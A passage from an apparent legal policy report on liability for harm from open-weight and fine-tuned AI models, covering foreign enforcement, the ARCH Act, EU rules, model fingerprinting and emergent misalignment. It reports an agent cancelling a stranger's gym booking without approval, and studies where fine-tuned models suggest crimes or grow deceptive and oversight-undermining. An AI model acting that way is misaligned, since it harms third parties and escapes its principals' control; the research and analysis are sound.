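*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House chairmen cited Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as examples of American companies that had adopted Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen are mainly worried about national security, and they argue in their report for reducing American dependence on China. They also found that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products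 without disclosing where it came from. This makes much of its use hard to track, which matters just as much for liability.

### Collecting money from a developer abroad

A victim who wins a case against a foreign developer must still collect the money. An American court can order the seizure of the developer's property in the United States, but for property in China the victim has to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. No treaty between the two countries requires it to do so. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments since 2017, when a court in Wuhan enforced one because an American court had earlier enforced a Chinese judgment. They can refuse if a judgment would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest, and a $12 billion award against a leading AI company would give them a strong reason to look for grounds to refuse.

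The case may fail before that, because the US Constitution requires a sufficient connection between a foreign company and the state where the victim sues. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker seriously injured his hand in a British company's machine. The US Supreme Court ruled that he could not sue the company in New Jersey because it had not directed its business there. A developer that only posted files on a public website could make a similar argument. The ARCH Act would cover any model that people access from within the state, but a state law can't override the constitutional requirement.

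A foreign company may pay to keep its access to the American market. American homeowners sued the Chinese manufacturer Taishan over defective drywall. After Taishan stopped taking part in the case, a federal judge barred it in 2014 from doing business in the United States until it returned, and in 2019 it agreed to a $248 million settlement. Alibaba, which sells services around the world, would be open to the same pressure. A small laboratory that only publishes free models would lose much less from such a ban.

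### Keeping the developer liable for five years

Tsalidis's ARCH Act has a separate clause for open-weight releases. A frontier developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any use of that model, or of any model derived from it, within five years of release. If the person running the copy is anonymous or has no money, the developer pays. Since the developer can't intervene after release, the clause gives it a reason to test carefully before publishing, or not to publish at all.

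A five-year limit makes the risk easier to insure than liability with no end date. But victims would have six years to sue after discovering an injury, so an insurer could still face a lawsuit eleven years after release over an injury at the end of the fifth year. The limit is also somewhat arbitrary, because a downloaded copy works just as well in its sixth year.

The bill doesn't specify how this clause fits with its general rule, which makes developers liable for catastrophes, foreseeable or not, with no time limit. If the open-weight clause replaces the general rule, a developer that gives up control of its model faces lighter liability than one that keeps it. If both apply, the five-year limit has little effect. Courts would have to choose between these readings unless legislators settled the question first.

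The developers of many open models might also fall below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of a training run multiplies the number of parameters the model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

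This is about 3% of the threshold. Newer models are larger, and a state could choose a lower threshold. But if no developer of a model crossed the threshold, the bill would make nobody liable for a catastrophe the model caused.

Strict liability can also block releases that would do more good than harm. Let *R* be what a developer expects to earn from publishing a model and *B* the benefit to everyone else. Let *q* be the chance that publication leads to a catastrophe, *L* the resulting loss and *K* the most the developer can pay. Society gains from publication if

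*R* + *B* > *qL*,

but a strictly liable developer gains only if

*R* > *q* × min(*L*, *K*),

where min(*L*, *K*) is the smaller of the loss and what the developer can pay. When a model is free, *B* may be many times larger than *R*.

Suppose a developer would earn $100 million from a release that brings other people $500 million of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $12 billion catastrophe. The expected damage is $120 million, so society would gain $480 million on average. But a developer able to pay the full $12 billion would keep the model private, because its expected liability exceeds its earnings. Now suppose the chance is 10%. The expected damage rises to $1.2 billion, and society would lose $600 million on average. A developer with only $500 million to lose would still publish, because its expected liability is $50 million. Liability could therefore deter a rich developer with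 a fairly safe model while having little effect on a poor one with a dangerous model.

### Making the runner, a host or a sponsor liable

Lawmakers could instead make whoever runs the copy liable. This would suit ordinary business use, where the business running the copy chooses the agent's permissions and can switch it off. But victims get nothing if whoever runs the copy has no money, and in practice they can't sue someone they can't identify. The House Homeland Security Committee's report describes attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Holding that attacker strictly liable would do little for the banks or their customers.

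A company that runs open models for paying customers is easier to hold responsible, because it usually has their account details and can cut them off. If a customer disappeared, the company could pay the victims from its own assets and insurance. A website that only stores model files has much less control. Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models and could not test them all. If it faced strict liability for every download, it would probably remove many harmless models, and people looking for dangerous ones could get them elsewhere. Making either kind of host liable would not cover harm from a copy that an anonymous person gets from a friend and runs at home, since no host is involved.

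Another possibility is to allow the release of a powerful model only if a registered and insured company agrees to sponsor it. The sponsor might be the developer or a large business that wants to use the model. If whoever ran the model was anonymous or penniless, the sponsor's insurer would pay for the harm up to the policy limit, much as a shipowner's insurer pays for an oil spill.

A rule limited to the most capable models would affect few releases and could leave most publishers alone. 华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Among models of known size, those with more than 100 billion parameters accounted for only 1% of downloads, though size is an imperfect measure of danger.

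For those releases, insurance would be expensive. At the rates insurers quoted to Trout, $300 million of catastrophe cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, or $90 million to $150 million over five years. The insurer also couldn't inspect the copies or require people to use them safely. A foreign developer might publish without a sponsor. Governments could respond by telling cloud companies and large businesses not to use unsponsored models, but this would not stop someone from running one on their own hardware.

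If lawmakers make no one specially liable, victims have to rely on ordinary liability law. Whoever ran the model would pay if they could be identified, had been careless and had the money. If they were anonymous or penniless, the victims would bear the loss unless they could prove that someone else, such as the developer, had been careless. Open-weight models would remain easy to publish, partly because third parties would bear some of the losses the models cause.

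### The open-source exclusion in EU law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes a middle course by excluding noncommercial open-source software. Under its recitals, putting such software on an open repository does not by itself count as placing a product on the market. The same generally applies to free software from nonprofit organizations. A university that published a model for anyone to use would usually be outside the Directive.

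A developer loses the exclusion when it supplies the software commercially, either by charging a price or by requiring personal data and using it for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a manufacturer builds free software into a commercial product, it can be liable for defects in that software, but the software's noncommercial author cannot. People injured by the product can therefore still claim against a company. But if an anonymous person harms someone by running a university's free model, the victim has no one to claim compensation from under the Directive.

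Courts may have trouble applying the exclusion to a company like Alibaba, which gives away models but sells cloud services that run them. A court could reasonably treat the free release as part of that business. Some open-weight models might not qualify as open source, which the recitals describe as software whose source code is openly available and which users can freely use, modify and redistribute. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none disclosed the training data information that a widely used definition of open source requires. The House chairmen also found that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, which is hard to reconcile with free use.

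### Whether open models deserve special treatment

Supporters of open models say these models keep a few companies from owning AI. Prices give this some support. 凤凰网 reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens, against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that GLM-5.2 did better in a web design test. If Zhipu had to insure against every use of its model, it would probably raise the price, or it might stop publishing the weights.

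In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) argues that developers of open models should meet the same legal and ethical standards as everyone else. Atkinson teaches at the University of Texas and used to be a lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes open models. He contends that open releases have not really disrupted the dominant companies. Open models have become more widely used since he wrote, which weakens this point, though some of the most popular ones come from companies as large as Alibaba. He argues more convincingly that a public benefit does not excuse a developer from responsibility for the harm it causes.

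Open models help research because scientists can look inside them, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version and check a developer's claims for themselves. Atkinson accepts this and proposes a narrow legal safe harbor for research. To qualify, an institution would have to be a nonprofit whose main purpose was science, not product development. It would have to forbid commercial use, require users to share their changes on the same terms, and give access only to verified researchers at nonprofits. Alibaba's Qwen models would not qualify, and neither would a university's model that anyone could download.

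The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows another benefit of open weights. Stan reports that the company tried to analyze records of the break-in with commercial American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained attack code. The company then used a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyze more than 17,000 events. This is good evidence that defenders need models without such strict safeguards. But it comes from a company whose business is hosting open models, and closed developers could meet part of the need by giving verified security teams special access.

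Advocates also argue that courts and regulators should consider only the risk that a release adds to what is already available. If a criminal could do the same thing with another free model, one more release makes little difference. This is a sensible test of whether a single release is dangerous, but Zhipu's model would not clearly pass it. The House chairmen report that its hacking ability was comparable to that of an American model whose developer, five months earlier, had considered it too dangerous for general release.

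The comparison also becomes less reassuring when many developers rely on it. Suppose five releases each raise the yearly chance of a $12 billion catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. Each developer can call its contribution small, but together the releases add $120 million a year in expected damage. In court, every developer could argue that the attacker would have used another developer's model instead. If judges accepted this, a victim might be unable to recover damages from any of them.

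Equal legal standards would still burden a developer more if it publishes its weights. A closed developer can fix flaws, block dangerous customers and raise prices slightly to cover insurance. An open developer can do none of this for copies that other people run. One answer is that the developer chose to give up these powers and should accept the consequences. This is persuasive for a company that publishes a dangerous model to win customers for its cloud service, but less so for a nonprofit whose model adds little risk. Atkinson's principle doesn't require strict liability for open models unless closed models face it too. Under present law, it mainly means that an open developer should pay when it has been careless.

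### Proving where a modified model came from

Any rule that holds the original developer liable depends on proving which developer that was. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that responsibility for harmful content from a fine-tuned model is hard to attribute without knowing which model it was built from. Researchers have therefore developed "fingerprints," tests that look for features a modified model inherits from the original.

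Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use multiple-choice questions to test whether a suspect model is related to an original model. They select questions that the original consistently gets wrong in a way that unrelated models rarely do, then put them to the suspect model, much as a teacher might detect copying by looking for the same unusual mistakes in two exams. In one demonstration with 40 selected questions, a related model gave the original's answer 39 times and an unrelated model 10 times. The test needs no access to the suspect model's weights, so investigators could use it on an agent that they can reach only through the internet.

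Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly matching 1% of unrelated ones. These are impressive results, but a court would need to know how many possible originals the investigators had considered. Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates, and exactly one is the true original. On average the test would match the true one 0.878 times and the other 99 a total of 0.99 times. The chance that any particular match is correct is then

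0.878 ÷ (0.878 + 0.99) ≈ 47%.

That falls just short of the usual civil standard, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. If other evidence narrowed the candidates to ten, all equally likely, the figure would rise to about 91%. Download records or a file name could therefore matter as much as the test.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test, which is a reasonable assumption about an ordinary business but not about a criminal. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* uses the internal patterns behind a model's refusals to identify its origin. The method worked well on 76 modified models, including fine-tuned and merged ones, but was more vulnerable when someone had attacked the model's safety training, as a person preparing a model for a crime might well do.

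Investigators have more evidence if they can obtain the model's files. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) presents a test whose similarity scores stayed close to 1, the maximum, for every fine-tuned model tested. An older method that compares the weights failed almost completely after pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. A defendant could therefore challenge a result by showing that the investigators used a test unsuited to the changes made to the model.

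Models can behave similarly without descending from the same original. In *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), two models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48 for similarity, higher than the 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same original. For five models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model, the test always ranked the true base model among the top two candidates, but ranked it first only once (average rank 1.8). Investigators could use such a test to choose whom to examine further, but it would be weak evidence on its own for a multibillion-dollar award.

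The ARCH Act also covers developers whose models contributed through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The House chairmen say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models. Read literally, the bill might make an American company liable for a Chinese open model that copied its product without permission. The company could argue that its contribution was too remote. The court would then have to determine which models' outputs were used to train the Chinese model, as well as which model it was built from.

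### The $12 billion accident with a downloaded model

Suppose the developer in the shipping case had published its model's weights two years before the accident. An unknown person fine-tuned the model for freight and payment work and posted it under a new name, with nothing to show where it came from. The deployer downloaded this version and ran the agent on rented servers. The agent caused the same $12 billion in damage.

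Under the ARCH Act, the victims would have to prove that the renamed model came from this developer, that the developer had crossed the computing threshold, and that the accident was reasonably foreseeable and met the bill's definition of a catastrophe. Since the deployer has a copy of the model, a court could order the deployer to hand over the files for testing. The developer would probably argue that an unknown modifier's work on payment systems was unforeseeable, and that the modifier should be liable instead.

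The table compares the possible rules for a case in which the deployer was careless and has $2 billion, and the cloud provider did nothing wrong. Only the rule that makes the runner alone liable bars claims against others. The last column covers the case in which an anonymous person, instead of the deployer, ran the agent.

| Rule | Victims receive if the deployer ran the agent | Victims receive if an anonymous person ran it |
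|---|---|---|
| Developer liable, with $20 billion that victims can reach | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Developer liable, but with only $500 million outside a country that won't enforce the judgment | $2.5 billion | $500 million |
| Runner alone liable | $2 billion | Nothing |
| Sponsor liable, with $1 billion of insurance and no other assets | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Ordinary negligence law, if only the runner was careless | $2 billion | Nothing |

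Ordinary negligence law would give the victims far more if they could show that the developer was careless in publishing the model. Under joint and several liability, they could then collect the full $12 billion from the developer, provided they could reach its assets.

Someone who ran the agent anonymously on rented servers might still be identified, because a cloud provider that had checked its customers' identities could give investigators a name. That person might have no money, though. If the agent had run on the person's own computer, the victims might be able to trace only the model's developer, who could be in a country where they can't collect damages.

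## Fine-tuning and agents: when a changed model has a new operator

Firms often change a model before using it, or buy a version that someone else has changed. If a garage puts a much more powerful engine in a car and the brakes can't cope, most people would blame the garage, but if it only replaces the radio, the carmaker is still responsible for the brakes. A law that makes one party liable for a frontier model needs a similar line between changes that leave the developer responsible and changes that make the modifier responsible. Lawmakers have drawn several such lines, mostly for other purposes.

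### Four ways to change a model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a request with a suitable answer, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make such answers more likely. A freight company might use a few thousand past orders. A modifier can fine-tune a model on its own machines if it has the weights. It can also send its examples through the developer's interface, in which case the developer trains the model on its own machines and keeps the new weights, and the modifier never holds them.

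Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can acquire many of the teacher's skills without containing any of its weights. It may not acquire the teacher's safeguards, since that depends on which outputs were used to train it.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. It usually works best when the models share the same base model. Merging takes very little computing power, and the merged model can behave in ways that the makers of the original models haven't tested.

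Agent software does not change the model's weights. It gives the model a goal, carries out the commands the model writes, reports the results to the model and repeats the process until the task is finished. With agent software and a password, a model that could only explain how to cancel a booking as a chatbot can cancel it.

### The EU's one-third line

The EU AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model but doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The European Commission (2025) said in July guidelines that a modifier becomes the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission's indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

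For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is therefore 10²⁶ operations. A fine-tune that used 10²² operations would fall short of it by a factor of 10,000, however much it changed the model's behavior.

The formula applied earlier to DeepSeek-V3 shows how demanding this is. It puts the original training at about 6*PD* operations, for *P* parameters and *D* tokens, and fine-tuning on another *d* tokens at about 6*Pd*. The parameters cancel out, so the modifier crosses the line only if

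*d* > *D*/3.

If the developer used 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would need more than 5 trillion. A set of 6,000 examples with 300 tokens each contains 1.8 million tokens, so the modifier would need nearly 2.8 million times as many.

The Commission reasons that a developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk. This is a good reason to give the modifier new duties, but it doesn't mean the developer can foresee the effects of every smaller change. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the test and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

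The compute threshold mainly affects paperwork and safety checks. A modifier that crosses it usually has to document only its own changes, but takes on all the duties if the original model was in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines are not legally binding and apply only to the AI Act. A court deciding who should pay for an accident would not have to use them, and would have good reason not to, because the amount of computing used to change a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is.

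Oddly, the rule can also make a developer's customers responsible sooner if the developer keeps its figures secret. If a modifier doesn't know how much computing trained a systemic-risk model and can't estimate it, the threshold drops to a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For the model above, that is a thirtieth of the ordinary threshold.

Merging can have the opposite problem from fine-tuning, because the guidelines count the computing that trained the combined weights. Two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train would together count as 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ level at which the AI Act presumes a model to be among the most advanced. This would be true even if someone merged them on an ordinary server in an afternoon. If both came from one original, much of the total might be the same training run counted twice, which the guidelines don't address.

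For distillation, the guidelines leave out the computing that trained the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of private training data. At about two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 10²⁴ operations, which count toward the student's total. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on that data takes another 3 × 10²³. The total is 1.3 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold of 10²⁵, so the presumption doesn't apply to the student even if its teacher was a frontier model.

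### "Substantial modification" in EU product law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation, so its test is more relevant to a liable operator. As explained earlier, a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer itself. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) first looks to product safety rules to decide what counts as substantial. If those rules set no threshold, a change is substantial when it meets two conditions:

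- it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee;
- it makes the product more dangerous, or dangerous in a new or different way.

This test depends on what the change does, whatever its size. A fine-tune of 6,000 examples could qualify if it turned a writing assistant into a system that gives dangerous medical advice. DataGuidance, a legal information service, notes that the same principles apply to changes made through software updates or an AI system's continuous learning.

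Under the condition about foresight, liability would depend heavily on the developer's own risk assessment. If the developer of a general-purpose model wrote that customers may adapt it for any lawful business, few later changes would be unforeseen, and the developer would remain the only manufacturer. A developer that described a narrow set of uses could argue that almost every customer had gone beyond them. Courts would have to consider what a competent assessment would have covered, because otherwise the less thorough developer would face less liability.

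Control is just as important, and a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer carries out, authorizes or consents to it. A developer that invites customers to fine-tune through its interface consents in some sense, so it would probably remain responsible for the result. It also could not defend itself by proving that the defect appeared after the original release, because the Directive removes that defense for substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control. The modifier might still count as a manufacturer if it sold the changed model under its own name.

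An open-weight license is harder to classify. Read literally, a license that lets anyone change the model authorizes every change, so a commercial developer would be liable for what thousands of strangers do to it. A court might instead decide that control requires approving a particular modification. That reading fits the ordinary meaning of "control" better, since the developer of a downloaded model can't see most of the changes.

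A modifier that becomes a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect is related to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This makes sense for a car with a new engine and old brakes, but a neural network has no such separate parts, because fine-tuning can adjust weights throughout the model, and training it on one subject can change its behavior on others.

### Three American tests

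California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set an absolute threshold. Someone who fine-tuned a covered frontier model would have become the developer of the modified version only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on them. Otherwise, the original developer would have kept its duties for that version. A fine-tune of 10²² operations would have used 1/3,000 of the threshold compute.

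SB 53, which California passed the following year, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ for later training reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and is therefore a frontier developer.

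The law is less clear about a modifier that starts from another company's model. If the original training run counts toward the modifier's total, a firm could become a frontier developer by adding 10²² operations to a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ to train. But the definition of a frontier developer also refers to the computing "the person has used," which suggests that only the modifier's own computing counts. That reading is more sensible, since the other would give a small firm the same basic status as the company that built the model. Under either reading, SB 53 mainly imposes duties to publish and report, and doesn't determine who compensates victims.

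The ARCH Act decides that through its definition of the "chain of development." The chain covers the developer of any base model from which the harmful model came, any developer that did "material fine-tuning" or otherwise improved the harmful model's capabilities, and any developer that released weights enabling the harmful deployment. It also mentions retrieval-augmentation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. On this list alone, the modifier in the shipping case would be liable together with the developer.

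But Tsalidis defines the whole chain as a sequence of "frontier AI developers," who under the bill must have done a training run above 10²⁶ operations. The bill exempts everyone else. If a company that hasn't done a training run of that size fine-tunes a frontier model into something far more dangerous, it is outside the chain, even though a rival frontier developer that did the same work would be inside it.

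This gap matters little to victims when the original developer can pay and the modifier is small. It matters more when the modifier is a rich bank or manufacturer that has never trained a frontier model. Such a firm could pay for a large accident and may have caused it, but victims would have to prove that it was careless. Lawmakers could close the gap by dropping the 10²⁶ condition for firms that do material fine-tuning. They would then have to define "material," which the bill doesn't do.

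The table applies each test to a fine-tune of 10²² operations on a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶.

| Test | What it measures | Does the modifier become responsible? | What responsibility means |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | Computing, relative to the original | No, by a factor of 10,000 | Documentation and safety duties |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Unforeseen change in use or performance, and added danger | Possibly, if the change was outside the developer's control | Strict liability to injured individuals |
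| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Computing and cost | No, by a factor of 3,000 | Safety duties |
| SB 53 | Total computing | Probably not | Duties to publish and report |
| ARCH Act | Material fine-tuning, but only by firms with their own run above 10²⁶ | No, for most firms | Strict liability for catastrophes |

### How narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misbehavior

Experiments since 2025 have shown that the amount of computing used to fine-tune a model can be a very poor guide to how much its behavior changes. That year, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

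*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and tested it more widely. The team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they produced three sets of answers (correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong) and fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set. They then asked the resulting models 44 test questions, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

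Training on the wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every field. When the researchers asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on the correct answers did not produce broad misalignment, which shows that the content of the examples caused the problem, rather than fine-tuning in general.

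Researchers have found the same effect in open-weight models, though its size varies greatly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT, on harmful advice about finance, extreme sports or medicine, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation. Only one of the six combinations, Qwen with the financial advice, showed significant misalignment, at 18% (plus or minus 8 points). The researchers concluded that the ordinary conversation had suppressed the effect.

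A modifier can therefore do serious damage with very little computing, but this doesn't always happen. Wang and colleagues found that the outcome depends on how much of the data is wrong. They also found that training a model to cheat on real coding tasks increased deception and attempts to undermine oversight, but did not make the model broadly misaligned.

### Why neither party is the sole cause

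The model behaved well until the modifier trained it on bad examples, but those examples contain nothing about robbing banks, so it isn't obvious that the modifier is to blame. Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the misbehavior inside GPT-4o, using a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into millions of separate patterns, or features. They found several that correspond to misaligned characters. Strengthening one of these, a "toxic persona," made the original GPT-4o misbehave without any fine-tuning, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

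*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that, in four open-weight models, fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthens features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening individual features directly produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been behaving well. The researchers traced these features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. The leading explanation is that the model acquires such characters during its original training and fine-tuning brings them out. If that is right, the misalignment would result from both the developer's training and the modifier's fine-tuning.

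The results for Qwen and Gemma show why this is awkward for a court. Lawyers often test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Qwen's 18% rate would probably have fallen to almost nothing if it had been trained on ordinary data instead of bad financial advice, and the rate was almost nothing when Gemma was used instead of Qwen. Each party can truthfully say that the problem would not have arisen without the other, and under this test each is responsible for all 18 points.

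One mathematical method, the Shapley value, divides a joint effect by averaging what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could arrive. Treating the negligible rates as zero, neither the model nor the data adds anything alone, and whichever arrives last adds all 18 points. The method therefore gives each a share of

½ × 0 + ½ × 18 = 9 points.

This even split would be the same whether the modifier had made an honest mistake or deliberately used dangerous data, so the number it gives a court doesn't show who should have acted differently.

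Other evidence suggests that the developer influences how a model behaves after fine-tuning, but does not settle by how much. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain answers, models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than models with it. But safety training made no meaningful difference with ordinary fine-tuning. A developer's lawyer could use that last result to argue that more safety training would not have helped.

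It would also be unfair to call a developer careless just because its training data included stories about villains. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning directly on such human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Removing every villain from a frontier model's training data would be a huge task, and nobody has shown that it would work.

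A negligence court would therefore do better to ask what precautions each party could have taken. The modifier knows where its examples came from and can check them. But subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so the most harmful examples may also be the hardest to spot. The modifier can also test the changed model with broad questions, including ones unrelated to the modifier's business. If it finds a problem, the repair may be easy. Wang and colleagues used just 200 good examples to completely reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code.

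If the developer still holds the weights, it can screen the examples that customers upload and check the model's internal features for warning signs. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed a problem before ordinary tests did. A customer using an interface can't see these features.

These studies mostly measured answers to written questions, and none showed fine-tuning causing an agent to corrupt payment records. In the shipping case, they would make a joint cause plausible, but the victims would still need evidence about this particular model, ideally from repeating the fine-tuning with different data and comparing the results.

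### The Australian booking agent

Agents make the question harder because several firms can contribute parts of a system without any of them changing the model's weights. The Australian fitness booking of August 2026 is a small example. *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the user, an employee of an AI company, had set up an agent with OpenClaw software and Anthropic's Claude model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, identifies the model as Opus 4.6 and describes OpenClaw as open-source software that runs on the user's own device.

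*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the agent first found a way to book classes further ahead than the system was supposed to allow. The user, who was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week, then asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that the booking system did not check who was canceling a reservation. It had tested this on the person in first place, and the cancellation had gone through.

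The user had asked whether a removal was possible, and the agent responded by carrying it out. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not undo it.

At least four parties contributed to the cancellation. Anthropic trained a model that could find the flaw and would exploit it. OpenClaw's developers wrote the software that let the model act. The user connected the two, gave the agent its task and asked the question that led to the cancellation. The maker of the booking system had left out a basic safeguard against one customer canceling another's place, as Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reported. The stranger would probably have kept the place if any one of the four had acted differently.

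ASD likewise addresses its advice to more than one group. It tells individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review what the agents do, and it tells firms that build online services to check who is making each request. Both pieces of advice are sensible, and neither requires retraining a model.

Connecting a model to software involves no training, so any test based on training compute would measure this agent's modification as zero. Under the European Commission's approach, the developer remains the provider of the model, while a firm that builds the model into an AI system and puts that system on the market may be the provider of the system. In the recitals to the Product Liability Directive, the European Union treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, so a company that sells a finished agent can be strictly liable for its defects.

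The Directive would not have made the Australian user liable even if the case had arisen in Europe. A person who makes a product for personal use can count as a manufacturer, but liability requires someone to supply the product, or first use it, in the course of a commercial activity. A business that assembles an agent for its own operations meets this requirement by using it commercially. The deployer in the shipping case built such an agent, so an individual hurt by it could treat the deployer as a manufacturer as well as a user.

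Under California's SB 53, catastrophic risk does not include harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. That would exclude an accident in which the model only summarized a document and a faulty payment program did the damage. It wouldn't exclude the booking agent on this ground, since the model found the flaw and used it.

### Which rule should decide

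A law could place liability on the last party to make a material change to the system. This produces one defendant, often the party that knows most about how people will use the system. But a developer could avoid liability by requiring each customer to complete a trivial round of fine-tuning. The rule would also discourage useful repairs. A hospital that fine-tuned a misaligned model on 200 good examples to correct it would become liable for everything the model did afterwards, so it might leave the model as it was.

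Lawmakers could reduce both problems by defining a material change as one that makes a particular kind of harm more likely. Someone would run the same tests before and after the modification, and responsibility for that kind of harm would pass to a new operator only if the results got worse. This resembles the Directive's idea of a new or increased hazard. The tests would need to be broad, because emergent misalignment appears on subjects far from the training data. A model that passed could still be dangerous, because the tests would not catch everything.

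Holding the party that set the task liable is simpler, and it works well when someone tells an agent to do harm. If the Australian user had ordered the agent to remove a stranger from the list, few people would object to making him pay. But he asked an ambiguous question and had little reason to expect a cancellation. The rule is also unclear when one agent instructs another, or when a company writes an agent's general instructions and its customers supply the individual requests.

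Shared liability lets victims claim against everyone who made a material contribution to the harm. It suits a joint cause such as emergent misalignment, because victims don't have to separate the effects of the model from those of the data. But each firm then needs insurance for the same accident, which channeling is meant to avoid. The firms must also divide the liability among themselves later, using the same poor evidence about causes.

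This can be hard on small suppliers, so the Directive lets a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product make a binding contractual promise not to seek repayment from that firm. Victims can still bring claims against both firms. A small modifier could negotiate such a clause to have a larger customer carry the risk, which would be a modest, voluntary form of economic channeling.

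### The modifier in the $12 billion case

In the original shipping case, the modifier fine-tuned the model through the developer's interface and can pay only $50 million. The table compares the rules, assuming each rule bars claims against anyone it does not make liable.

| Rule | Liable for the booking | Liable for the shipping accident | Shipping victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last party to change the weights materially | Anthropic, since nobody changed its model | The modifier | $50 million |
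| Last party to change any part of the system materially | The user who set up the agent | The deployer | $2 billion |
| Party that set the task | The user | The deployer | $2 billion |
| Strict, joint and several liability for the model's developer, its modifier and the deployer | Anthropic and the user | The developer, the modifier and the deployer | $12 billion |
| Developer liable despite later changes | Anthropic | The developer | $12 billion |

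If liability passes to the modifier, the victims recover less than half a cent for each dollar they lost, even if the modifier's fine-tuning did cause the accident. The ARCH Act avoids this result by leaving the developer liable. The bill's gap then hurts the developer, because the bill lets it seek contribution only from frontier developers, and the modifier is not one. Even if state law allowed a claim against the modifier, the developer would recover at most $50 million.

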